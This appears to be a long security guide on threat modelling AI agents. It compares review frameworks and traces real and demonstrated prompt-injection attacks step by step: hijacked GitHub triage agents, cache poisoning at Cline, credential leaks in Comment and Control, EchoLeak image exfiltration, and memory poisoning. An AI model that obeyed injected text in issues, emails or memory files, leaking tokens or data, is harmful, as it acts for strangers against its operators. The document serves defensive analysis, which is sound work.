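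Snyk's *Why Threat Modeling is the Best Defense for AI Agents* (2026) uses a small agent that investigates failed software builds to demonstrate the problem. The agent has one tool that reads build logs and another that posts comments on a public page. Both tools have appropriate permissions and no bugs. An attacker hides instructions in the description of a proposed code change, and the agent copies four secrets from the logs into a public comment. The example is a little too convenient, because a careful reviewer of the build system would have objected to secrets in the logs before considering the agent.

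Another of Snyk's examples avoids this weakness and doesn't need an attacker. One agent queries a customer database, and another posts updates to Slack. A user asks for a report on the top five customers to be shared on Slack. A coordinating program selects the Slack agent before anyone knows what the report will contain, and that agent posts customers' names, email addresses and balances in a public channel. Both agents stay within their permissions. In the demonstration, the coordinator only searches the request for the word "slack" in place of a model's decision, so the example shows that this combination is possible but not how often a real model would choose it.

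### STRIDE applied to the path

A reviewer can use the same six threat types on a whole path. For the example assistant, the two reviews might come out like this:

| Threat type | Component by component | Along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Customers and employees log in with their own accounts | A stranger's text has the effect of an employee's instruction |
| Tampering | Only authorised accounts can change the live servers | A stranger chooses which version an authorised account installs |
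| Repudiation | The pipeline records which token started each run | The record has the assistant's token but not the ticket behind the request |
| Information disclosure | Replies go only to the customer who opened the ticket | A reply can give an attacker the version number he needs |
| Denial of service | The form limits how many tickets an account can file | A single ticket can take the service down by restoring a broken version |
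| Elevation of privilege | The assistant's token can only start the pipeline | Someone with a trial account can start a production deployment |

All the entries in the middle and right-hand columns can be true at the same time. In the component review, the reviewer checks whether the caller has permission to make the call, and when reviewing the path, the reviewer also checks who caused the caller to make it.

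Some practitioners reply that the fault is in how people use STRIDE, not in STRIDE itself. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, argues that "AI doesn't break STRIDE" but does break the assumption that each part of a system has a fixed role, since an agent can be a process, a data store and an actor all at once. It considers STRIDE sufficient for an agent that only passes requests to an internal database, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. For more complex systems, it mentions organisations that treat their own agents as insider threats from the start. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* also applies STRIDE to AI, listing prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, and Shostack + Friends' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* expects that frameworks like STRIDE can be extended to AI.

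The reply is largely right, provided the reviewers have a good data-flow diagram. Such a diagram shows the people, programs and data stores in a system, the data that passes between them, and the trust boundaries it crosses. Suppose the diagram for the example assistant has three boxes, for the ticket system, the assistant and the pipeline. All three belong to the company, so nothing seems to cross a trust boundary after the customer submits the form. A better diagram includes the ticket's author and labels each later arrow with everyone who can influence the data it carries. The arrow from the assistant to the pipeline is then labelled "anyone with a trial account", and a reviewer who checks it for elevation of privilege will find the path.

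Schneider accepts that STRIDE exposes an EchoLeak-style attack when the reviewer applies it to the path. The remaining dispute is whether reviewers will do that without a reminder. Both sides argue from worked examples, and both sell security assessments. A fair test would give the same agent to several teams using different methods and count the attack paths each team found. Until someone runs one, a company that already uses STRIDE has little reason to abandon it, but it should add authors to its diagrams and review whole paths.

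### Choosing among the other aids

Several newer frameworks are available for AI systems, and they're easier to choose between by what a reviewer would use each one to find out:

| Aid | Question it helps to answer | Use in building a path |
|---|---|---|
| Evil user stories | Who wants what, and what harm follows? | Writing the goal |
| Five zones | Where does the attacker's text enter, and where does it go next? | Working forwards |
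| STRIDE | What could go wrong at this point or along this flow? | Checking steps and joins |
| MITRE ATLAS | Which techniques do attackers use against AI systems? | Filling in mechanisms and finding precedents |
| MAESTRO | Which layer of the system has nobody examined? | Looking for missing paths |
| Promptware kill chain | How could the attack continue or spread after the injection? | Extending a path that stops too early |

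Schneider's five zones are input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. They follow the route an attacker's text takes through an agent, so they suit the forward search. The direct path through the example assistant goes from input surfaces to tool execution. The assistant doesn't communicate with other agents, and its only memory is the context of the current task, so the last two zones take little time to check.

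The researcher Ken Huang introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), a framework published by the Cloud Security Alliance. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. Nothing in the example assistant's tree belongs to evaluation and observability. A reviewer who notices this might ask whether an attacker could hide the deployment from whoever watches the logs.

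*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a scanning tool that uses MAESTRO's seven layers. Leath and Huang ran it on the code of a representative agent with five tools, including one that runs shell commands. The scan found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Four of the threats were medium-severity findings that data crossed a trust boundary unchecked. A busy team might postpone any one of them, but together they meant that nothing checked the user's input between the chat and the database. Leath and Huang credit MAESTRO with making this combination visible. However, they built the tool themselves, and the combination may have become visible because the tool traced data through the whole system, which a reviewer could also do without the layers.

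The layer labels aren't very precise. Bishop Fox puts an agent with excessive permissions in the security and compliance layer in one example and in the deployment and infrastructure layer in another. Leath and Huang place tool execution in layer 3 at one point and layer 4 at another. This doesn't matter much if the layers are used as a checklist for finding gaps, but two teams may file the same path under different layers.

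MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It grew out of a matrix by Microsoft and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, which they modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattack techniques. According to Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021), the original matrix came with case studies of attacks on production systems. Shostack + Friends consider ATLAS more relevant to companies that operate or call a model than to those that train one, so it suits the example assistant. A matching technique shows the reviewer how a step could work and perhaps provides a precedent. But each technique describes only one kind of move, so the reviewer still has to check whether its result meets the next step's conditions in this system.

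These aids overlap, and a small team doesn't need all of them. The evil user story and the five steps are enough to build a first path. ATLAS and MAESTRO are more useful afterwards, for checking what the team has missed. Schneider also maps each item in a tree to an audit standard, AIUC-1, which helps more with certification than with finding attack paths.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for a way to stop it at each one. Brodt and colleagues proposed one for "promptware", their name for prompts that behave like malware. The February 2026 version has seven stages:

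1. Initial access. The attacker's text gets into the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation. The attacker overcomes the model's refusals, which most people call jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance. The injected text gets the model to find out which files, tools and services are within reach.
4. Persistence. The text survives beyond one task, either in the agent's memory or in a document that the agent may fetch again.
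5. Command and control. The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement. The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems.
7. Actions on objective. The attacker steals data, moves money, runs code or does whatever else he came for.

The paper reviews 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and reports that at least 21 crossed four or more stages. The introduction gives a lower figure of at least 15, which matches the subtotal for 2025 and 2026, and the table of stages by time period adds up to 22. No attack crossed more than five stages, and the earliest, from 2023, crossed only two or three.

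So it's a mistake to end the analysis at the injection, but the count doesn't measure what share of real attacks are this long. The 36 cases are prominent, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reasons to show how far an attack can go. The paper also counts persistence generously. It lists four stages for a 2024 attack on Slack's AI assistant: a message in a public channel, an instruction that overrides the assistant's own, the continued presence of that message in the workspace, and the leak of private messages. Another analyst might treat the first and third as one step.

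Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip or combine stages. Reconnaissance is unnecessary when the attacker already knows the target. Command and control requires persistence, but the attack can succeed without either. In a shorter essay, they trace an attack that began with a calendar invitation and ended with Google's assistant secretly streaming video of the user. That attack involved neither reconnaissance nor command and control.

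The example assistant's direct path is also incomplete by this standard. The ticket provides initial access, and the deployment is the action on objective. Starting deployments is part of the assistant's job, so the attacker may have no refusal to overcome. The assistant keeps no memory and fetches no further instructions. The path is more dangerous with fewer stages because the attacker has less to do, but a reviewer who expected all seven might dismiss it as unrealistic. Reviewers can better use the stages as a list of possible extensions. Persistence, for instance, might lead them to the wiki branch, in which the injected text stays in the wiki until a later search retrieves it.

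The term "privilege escalation" has two meanings here. In ordinary security work, an attacker escalates privileges by gaining permissions he didn't have. In the kill chain, the permissions stay the same, but the model becomes more willing to use them. The direct path therefore involves no privilege escalation in the kill chain's sense, but it's clearly elevation of privilege in STRIDE, because someone with a trial account gets the use of a token that starts production deployments. The fixes differ too, since training a model to refuse more requests doesn't narrow a token's permissions. In the record of a path, it's clearer to write "the model stops refusing" or "the attacker gains the use of the deployment token".

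## Documented attack paths traced step by step

The hijack is the only step in the example assistant's attack path that still lacks evidence. Published cases can supply some, because researchers have hijacked similar agents and attackers have tried to. These cases also include later steps that few reviewers would think of on their own, such as a stranger's text reaching a software release through a cache.

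Seven parts are enough to describe each case: the entry point, the hijack, the tool, the agent identity, the pivot, the effect, and the control that would have blocked the path. The pivot, the only new part, is the step where an attacker uses control of one system to gain control of another with more authority.

Who carried out each step also matters. A researcher who attacks a copy of a system shows that a step can work, but not that anyone has used it on the real system. After a real attack, the damage is certain, but investigators often have to reconstruct the route from incomplete records.

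### Cline: from an issue title to a published release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in their editors or from the command line. Its maintainers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request). On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow, or automated job, that started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, so that Claude could analyse it and respond. The workflow ran on temporary machines in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs.

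Two settings made the job dangerous. As Rizwan explains in Cline's post-mortem, one let any GitHub user trigger it, and the other gave Claude a shell, a tool that can run any command on the machine. The workflow also inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how these choices could lead to a malicious release:

| Part | At Cline | Evidence |
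|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The title of a public issue | The workflow's configuration |
| Hijack | Claude treats text in the title as part of its task and installs a package | Khan's tests on a copy of the repository |
| Tool | The shell, through which the package runs the attacker's code | The same tests |
| Agent identity | The triage job's token, which can read the repository and write to issues | The workflow's configuration |
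| Pivot | A poisoned cache entry carries the attacker's code into the nightly release job | The configuration, and suspicious failures in that job |
| Effect | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool | Cline's comparison of the published files |
| Cut | No shell in the triage job, or no cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials | Cline removed the triage job and those caches afterwards |

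Khan's test title reported a problem with a tool and asked Claude to install a helper package before continuing the triage. It didn't ask for a password or a key, and coding agents install packages all the time, so Claude had little reason to refuse. The package came with a script that ran automatically during installation, before Claude could inspect it. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt, although Khan doesn't say how many he made. He ran the tests with his own API key and a copy of Cline's repository with one minor change for logging. The tests are good evidence that the hijack worked with Cline's settings, but they don't show whether anyone had tried it on Cline itself.

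### Why the triage job's limited permissions did not contain the path

The triage job's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't push code. According to Khan, the only secret the job directly exposed was the key for calling Claude. A reviewer who considered only this access would probably have expected a stolen API key and some strange comments at worst.

But the token's permissions didn't restrict access to the cache. Any workflow in a GitHub repository can read and write the repository's cache, even if its configuration never mentions caching. The triage job and the nightly release job, which published a preview version of Cline, both ran on the default branch (the main version of the code), so they shared a cache.

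A job can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job's token had no permission to delete one. However, when a repository's cache grows past 10 GB, GitHub removes the least recently used entries. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the legitimate entries, then save poisoned ones under the same names. This became much easier on 20 November 2025, a month before Cline added the triage job, when GitHub began removing entries immediately instead of every 24 hours. The job could therefore get cache entries deleted without having permission to delete them, and a list of its permissions would not have shown this.

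The next nightly release job would restore the poisoned files and run the attacker's code on the machine that held the publishing credentials. Cline's production release job didn't use the cache, but the nightly credentials could publish production versions too. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions, issue tokens per publisher, not per extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one publisher. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can limit a token to one package, but Cline published both versions of its command-line tool as the same package.

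The pivot doesn't depend on a language model. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes cache poisoning at Angular, a web framework, from a job that had a read-only token and used no secrets. The attacker's text entered through a branch name, which the job inserted into a shell command. At Cline, an agent with shell access took the place of that coding error. Reviewers can therefore take the second half of many attack paths from ordinary research on build systems.

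Cline also had an approval step, but it applied only to the company's own release process. After the disclosure, the company told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval and that this had helped to reduce exposure. However, anyone who held the npm token could publish to npm directly, and someone did so on 17 February.

Cline already had a stronger protection, trusted publishing, which failed for the same reason. With trusted publishing, npm accepts a package because it comes from a particular workflow, without a long-lived token. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, found that earlier legitimate releases had used this method, while the unauthorised version came from a user account and had no attestation, the signed record that links a package to its source code. Plate (2026) points out that the attacker apparently used a long-lived token to bypass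 trusted publishing. Cline still allowed publishing with such tokens, so an attacker who had one did not need to go through the trusted workflow. Plate's advice, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), is to disable publishing through traditional tokens as well as enabling trusted publishing.

### The Cline timeline and what remains unconfirmed

The order of events is fairly well documented. Cline's post-mortem covers the company's own actions, Khan recorded his attempts to report the flaw, and Bargury used an AI tool to reconstruct deleted activity from public GitHub records (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026).

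| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage job |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; his later messages get no substantive reply |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injected title in Cline's real repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that Khan associates with a poisoned cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the triage job within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
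| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan he has working npm and OpenVSX credentials; Khan forwards the message to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and seven minutes later marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

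Cline's statement of 11 February was wrong. Rizwan reports that someone had deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. The company had replaced the tokens for the two extension sites on 9 February, which probably explains why the attack affected only the command-line tool.

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Its only functional change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's machine. Cline compared the files with the previous release and found that the program itself was identical. It also audited every release since 21 December on four distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version. The audit was not independent, but outsiders could partly repeat its method, which matched each release to source code and a recorded workflow run.

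The figure of about 4,000 comes from Likhith, who counted downloads, though reports often call them installations. Automated builds and copies of the registry also download packages, and one developer may download the same version several times. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft's threat intelligence team noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of people who ended up with OpenClaw remains unknown.

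Sources also disagree about the severity. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, rates it low. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run a permanent background service with access to the user's files and credentials. Plate replies that the installation didn't include or start that service, which supports the low rating for what users received. Bargury objects to any low rating for a compromised release channel. His objection is also reasonable, because whoever held the token could have put a different script in the package.

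The theft of the token is the least certain part. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have reached the publishing credentials through the triage job, but gives no date or log for the theft. When Khan first published, he thought someone had poisoned Cline's caches. He called the triage job the most obvious way in, but said this was unclear.

Bargury later found the issue opened on 28 January. Its title closely resembled tests that Khan had run in early January on a copy of the repository that was public at the time. An account with a name similar to that of GitHub's own automation account opened the issue and closed it within five minutes. Bargury is highly confident that this account stole the credentials and published version 2.3.0. He thinks it probably belonged to a bug-bounty hunter, because it had tried a different injection on another company's test repository the day before. Khan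 holds a similar view of the theft, and Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes him as saying that another actor found his test and used it to obtain Cline's credentials.

That makes the triage job by far the most likely route, but the evidence still has a gap between the issue and the token. Bargury writes in one place that he couldn't recover the attacker's script but lists it as recovered in another, and he doesn't reproduce it. Neither he nor Khan presents a record of the token leaving the release job. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Whoever took the token may not have published the package.

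A fair path record would label the hijack and the shell "demonstrated in a copy", the pivot and the theft "strongly suspected", and the release "confirmed". The unconfirmed steps don't weaken the case for fixing the path, because Cline's configuration would have allowed it whether or not this attacker used it.

### PromptPwnd: the pattern before Cline

Cline's mistake already had a name when the company made it. In early December 2025 the security firm Aikido published PromptPwnd, a pattern it had found in workflows that used Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own AI service. In the seven parts, it looks like this:

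- Entry point: an issue, a proposed code change or a commit message.
- Hijack: the workflow inserts that text into the agent's prompt, and the agent follows it.
- Tool: a shell, or functions that edit issues and code.
- Agent identity: the workflow's token, often with write access.
- Pivot: none, if the workflow already holds valuable credentials.
- Effect: the agent discloses a credential or changes the repository.
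- Cut: no powerful tools in any workflow that strangers can trigger.

Aikido demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini CLI repository in a research test, and Google fixed the flaw. Khan notes that Aikido publicly described the exact misconfiguration in Cline's workflow. Cline added its triage job a few weeks later.

An injected prompt can cause an action even if the agent has no tool for it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) distinguishes "prompt-to-agent" paths, in which a stranger's text reaches the agent's prompt, from "prompt-to-script" paths, in which the agent's answer reaches a script. In its example, adapted from a workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository, the agent chooses labels for an issue and a later script applies them. The script changes the issue with its own permissions, so a reviewer who lists only the agent's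 tools would miss this path. Similarly, removing the deployment function from the example assistant's tool list wouldn't close the path if an ordinary program deployed the version number the assistant returned.

### Comment and Control: three vendors, one pattern

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, published attacks on three GitHub agents under the name Comment and Control. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his post, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds the vendors' later responses.

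| Part | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The title of a pull request, which is a proposed code change | An issue's title and comments | Text in an issue that GitHub doesn't display |
| Hijack | Automatic, when the job reviews the change | Automatic, when the job handles the issue | After a maintainer assigns the issue to Copilot |
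| Tool | Shell | A function that posts comments | Shell, and a function that saves code changes |
| Agent identity | A job that inherits all the workflow's credentials | A job that holds a Gemini API key | A job whose parent process holds several tokens |
| Pivot | None | None | None |
| Effect | Credentials appear in a comment and in the job's log | The API key appears in a public comment | Four credentials appear, encoded, in a pull request |
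| Cut | No shell for an agent that only reviews code | No key within reach of the agent's tools | No tokens on the machine where the agent runs commands |

None of the three attacks needed a pivot, because the credentials were on the same machine as the agent. Nor did the attacker need a server to receive the stolen data, because the agents' normal output was public. At Cline, by contrast, the triage job held little of value, so an attacker had to go through the cache.

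These were demonstrations that ended with a disclosed credential. Whether that leads to a production change depends on what the credential can do. GitHub doesn't give secrets to jobs started by pull requests from outsiders' forks unless the maintainers choose a setting that allows it, so a reviewer should check that setting before copying the first column into a threat model.

The Copilot case is the most informative because GitHub had added three protections around the agent. A filter removed credentials from the shell's environment, but they were still in the parent process, which the shell could inspect. A scanner looked for tokens in the agent's changes, but it recognised them only in their usual form, not when encoded. A firewall restricted the agent's network connections, but it had to allow connections to GitHub because the agent delivers its work there.

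The maintainer's role in the Copilot case was also a weaker safeguard than it seems. He had to assign the issue, but the instructions were in text that GitHub hides from human readers, so he approved something different from what the agent received. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of the same research, describes a second way around human review, in which the attacker posts harmless text, waits for someone to approve it, and edits it before the agent reads it.

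The vendors mostly responded by making the specific demonstrations harder to reproduce, and none of their responses cut the attack path. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and blocked the one command that Guan had used to list the credentials. Guan replied that another command gives the same result. Google added warnings to the agent's instructions but left its tools unchanged. GitHub called the exposure a known limitation of its design.

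Microsoft separately found a gap in Anthropic's Claude Code Action that shows the problem with protecting one tool at a time. The action could remove credentials from the environment of commands run through the shell, but the agent's file-reading tool didn't have the same protection. Because Linux also makes a process's environment available as a file, the agent could read the workflow's API key without using the shell. Such a gap is easier to notice in an inventory with a separate line for each function.

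Fendley and colleagues also built a tool, JAW, that searches for such paths automatically. It considers a workflow hijackable if an attacker's text enters the prompt, credentials are accessible while the agent runs, and the agent is able to read and disclose them. JAW goes about this in three steps:

1. It works out which events start the agent and what text an attacker would have to supply to trigger them.
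2. It runs the workflow with harmless markers in the attacker's fields, and records where the markers end up in the model's prompt.
3. It tests which tools the agent can really use and what restrictions apply.

JAW then uses the results to write and refine an injection that fits. The paper reports 4,174 GitHub workflows that could be hijacked, spread over 15 widely used actions. This is a count of vulnerable configurations, not attacks. The three steps resemble what a reviewer does by hand when working forwards from the entry point and backwards from the effect, and a company with hundreds of workflows could automate them.

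The hijack can fail even when the rest of the path is open. *GitInject* (2026), which tests such attacks on working pipelines, used the text of a pull request to steal a GitHub token from a reviewer that used OpenAI's Codex. A similar request in an issue failed against two other agents, one built on Claude and one on Gemini. The paper attributes this to frontier models resisting direct requests for credentials better in issues than in pull requests. With so few cases, the different agents could also explain the results. The test also differs from Khan's, in which the title asked for a routine installation and never mentioned a secret.

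### What attackers have tried on GitHub

Demonstrations by researchers are much easier to find than records of attacks. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that people can't see but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents. More than half targeted agents that maintainers use to triage issues, review code or run automated jobs, the same role Claude had at Cline.

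One of them is an issue that someone opened in the Gemini CLI repository in July 2026. To a human reader it is an ordinary bug report. The hidden part addresses the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role, claims that the agent is in a maintenance mode, and asks it to use its shell to copy the job's GitHub token somewhere a later step might publish it. Written as a path:

- Entry point: hidden text in a public issue.
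- Hijack: a false claim about the agent's current task.
- Tool: the agent's real shell function, which the attacker named correctly.
- Agent identity: the workflow's GitHub token.
- Pivot: a variable that later steps in the same job can read.
- Intended effect: the token appears in a log or a comment.
- Cut: removing hidden text would stop this version, and removing the shell would stop the theft however the attacker worded it.

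About one in five of the attacks named the target's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read the project's workflow first, which is easy when it is public. Keeping the configuration private gives a company some protection, but it isn't reliable, since an agent may describe its own tools to anyone who asks.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models outside the real workflows. One small, fast model followed 19% of them, and none of the attacks worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments. The search is the largest survey of GitHub, but it covered only hidden text. It would not have counted the most damaging case known on GitHub, the injected title at Cline, because that title was visible to everyone.

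### Amazon Q: a planted prompt that arrived in an update

At Cline, injected text probably led to a compromised release. In July 2025, an attacker did the reverse with Amazon's coding assistant, using a compromised release to deliver an injected prompt. Amazon Q Developer's extension for the VS Code editor has public source code. According to Amazon Web Services' security bulletin, the attacker took a GitHub token with excessive permissions from a build service's configuration and used it to add malicious code to the repository. Amazon then shipped the code in version 1.84.0.

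The parts come in a different order here:

1. Entry point: the extension's source code, through the build service's token.
2. Pivot: the official release carries the attacker's change to developers' machines.
3. Hijack: the extension starts the agent with the planted prompt.
4. Tool: the shell and Amazon's command-line program for managing cloud resources.
5. Agent identity: the developer's own account and cloud credentials.
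6. Intended effect: the agent deletes local files and cloud resources.
7. Cut: a build token that can't change the source code.

The attacker completed the first two steps. The third failed because the malicious code contained a syntax error and didn't run. Amazon said that no customer resources were affected, and it replaced the compromised version with a clean one. The case is evidence that an attacker can get a destructive prompt into an official product, but not that the agent would have obeyed it.

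The prompt came with the extension, in the place where developers put their own instructions, rather than in a web page or an issue that the agent was reading. Controls on untrusted content would therefore have been useless. Even a model that perfectly separated the operator's instructions from everyone else's would have treated the prompt as the operator's. The developer's remaining protection was whatever limits applied to his cloud credentials. A developer whose everyday account could delete production databases had far more at stake than one whose account could only read them.

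### EchoLeak: disclosure without a click

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email and company documents. The attacker only had to send an email, and the attack involved no shell, no credentials and no change to any system.

- Entry point: an email from anyone outside the company.
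- Hijack: the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows the text in it.
- Tool: no separate function, only Copilot's ability to search and to include images in its answer.
- Agent identity: the employee's own access to mail and files.
- Pivot: an approved Microsoft service that would pass a request on to an outside address.
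- Effect: the employee's browser tries to load the image, and the image's address carries confidential text to the attacker.
- Cut: no automatic loading of images whose addresses the model has written.

The attack did not require the employee to open the email or click a link, but he did have to use Copilot. From his side, he asked an ordinary question about his work and received an answer.

Microsoft had defences at several of these points. A classifier looked for injections, but Aim's researchers avoided it by addressing the email to a human reader and never mentioning an assistant. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in a less common way. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but the attack got around this by using the approved Microsoft service. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected, so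 EchoLeak remains a demonstration on a real product.

A reviewer can miss this path because an image doesn't look like a tool. An inventory of Copilot's functions would probably have listed only searching and answering, which both just read data. The employee's browser sent the outgoing request after the model had finished. For the example assistant, the equivalent check is whether the support workers' chat program automatically loads images or link previews in the assistant's replies. If it does, customer data can leave through the chat, even without the function that answers tickets by email.

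### Memory: injected text that acts in a later session

In all the cases so far except Amazon Q, the attacker's text first takes effect while the agent handles the content containing it. A poisoned memory delays the damage until a later session. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this with ChatGPT in 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced a feature that remembers facts about the user. He first showed that a document or web page could get ChatGPT to save false memories. In September he combined this with data theft in the ChatGPT app for macOS.

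Cisco's security researchers described a more recent case, MemoryTrap, in 2026. They targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps memory files on the developer's computer.

| Part | ChatGPT memory (2024) | MemoryTrap (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A web page or document the user asks about | A package that a software project asks developers to install |
| Hijack | ChatGPT follows the text and saves an instruction as a memory | Later sessions treat the altered memory as trusted guidance |
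| Tool | The function that saves memories | The package's install script, which rewrites the memory files |
| Agent identity | The user's ChatGPT account | The developer's account on his own computer |
| Pivot | Every new conversation loads the memory | New sessions load the altered files, including in other projects |
| Effect | The app sends the user's later conversations to the attacker | The agent gives insecure advice about the developer's code |
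| Cut | No images from unapproved addresses, which closes the exit | No trusted status for files that other programs can rewrite |

After Rehberger's second demonstration, OpenAI blocked the route through which data left the app. Injected text could still create memories, so the same first steps could in principle lead to a different effect, such as false advice. Anthropic changed how Claude Code uses its memory after Cisco's report. Both cases are demonstrations and don't establish how often attackers do this.

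The two paths need different fixes. ChatGPT wrote the memory itself, so asking the user to confirm each new memory would have given him a chance to stop it. In MemoryTrap, an ordinary script changed the files, so a confirmation inside the agent would never have appeared. Stopping that attack would have required the developer to notice the changed files or the agent to treat them as untrusted content.

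Someone who investigates only the session where the damage occurs will find nothing from a stranger in the recorded context and could easily conclude that the model made a mistake. The wiki branch of the example assistant's tree has the same problem, even though the assistant has no memory.

### The step that mattered most in each case

In all these cases, a stranger used text or code to act with someone else's authority, but the design choice that allowed this came at a different step in each case. The table shows the step where a single change would have stopped the most versions of each attack, however the attacker worded the prompt.

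| Case | Researchers or attackers | Step that mattered most | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Researcher demonstrated the hijack; attacker published a release | Pivot | The release job ran files from a cache that the triage job could fill |
| PromptPwnd | Researchers | Tool | Workflows that strangers could trigger gave the agent powerful functions |
| Comment and Control | Researchers | Agent identity | The agent ran commands on a machine that held credentials |
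| Gemini CLI issue, July 2026 | Attacker attempted it; no theft confirmed | Tool | An agent that looked for duplicate issues had a shell |
| Amazon Q | Attacker shipped the prompt; it failed to run | Entry point | A build token could change the source code of an official release |
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Effect | The browser loaded an image from an address the model had written |
| ChatGPT memory | Researcher | Pivot | Text from one session became an instruction in every later one |
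| MemoryTrap | Researchers | Pivot | The agent trusted memory files that an install script could rewrite |

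## Estimating how likely a path is

An attack path works only if all its steps work, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Each factor has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have already happened. The example assistant rarely starts a deployment after reading a ticket, for instance, but once it has accepted an attacker's old version as the fix, it probably starts one almost every time. For a path with three steps, the calculation is:

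P(path) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

For the direct path from a public ticket to the deployment of an old version, suppose that support workers ask the assistant to handle every ticket and that it follows an injected instruction 2% of the time. Suppose also that the company has just added an automatic check to the pipeline, and the reviewer guesses there is a 50% chance that the pipeline will still accept the request. A single malicious ticket then succeeds with probability 1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

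### Retries

The attacker can file more tickets, though. If each ticket has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 tickets succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Whether they are independent depends on what the 0.5 stands for. The check might refuse about half of all requests for reasons unrelated to the version, for example because another release is in progress. Each ticket then has a separate chance of getting through, and 63% is right. More likely, the pipeline either always accepts unapproved versions or never does, and the reviewer doesn't know which. If it never accepts them, the attack fails however many tickets the attacker sends. If it always does, he needs only one hijack in 100 attempts. The probability is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 43%.

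The reviewer can easily resolve this uncertainty by requesting an unapproved version in a test copy of the pipeline. The result changes the estimate from 43% to either 0% or about 87%. Hardly anything the reviewer could learn about the model would change the estimate as much.

With the all-or-nothing pipeline, two possible improvements compare like this:

| Change | 100 malicious tickets | 1,000 malicious tickets |
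|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% |
| A model that follows injections a tenth as often (0.2%) | 9% | 43% |
| No deployment function | 0 | 0 |

The better model helps a lot, but an attacker can undo the improvement by filing ten times as many tickets. Removing the tool reduces the likelihood of this path to 0 however many tickets arrive, but the assistant could still persuade a support worker to get the old version deployed some other way.

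The assistant's attack tree has six paths to the same deployment. Adding their probabilities would be a mistake because all six need the same pipeline to accept the request. The reviewer guessed that the chance of this is 50%, and if that's right, the chance that at least one path succeeds can't exceed 50%.

The number of tickets also understates how often the attacker has tried. Someone attacking the example assistant could practise on the same commercial model before filing anything, as Khan rehearsed the Cline attack on a copy. The company would see only the wording that worked best. So the 2% should apply to the best text a capable attacker can find, which may be very different from the average text in a test.

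### What an attack success rate measures

Reviewers usually look for the hijack probability in published attack success rates, which give the share of injection attempts in a test that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. The rate is measured on the tester's agent, with the tester's tools and attacks.

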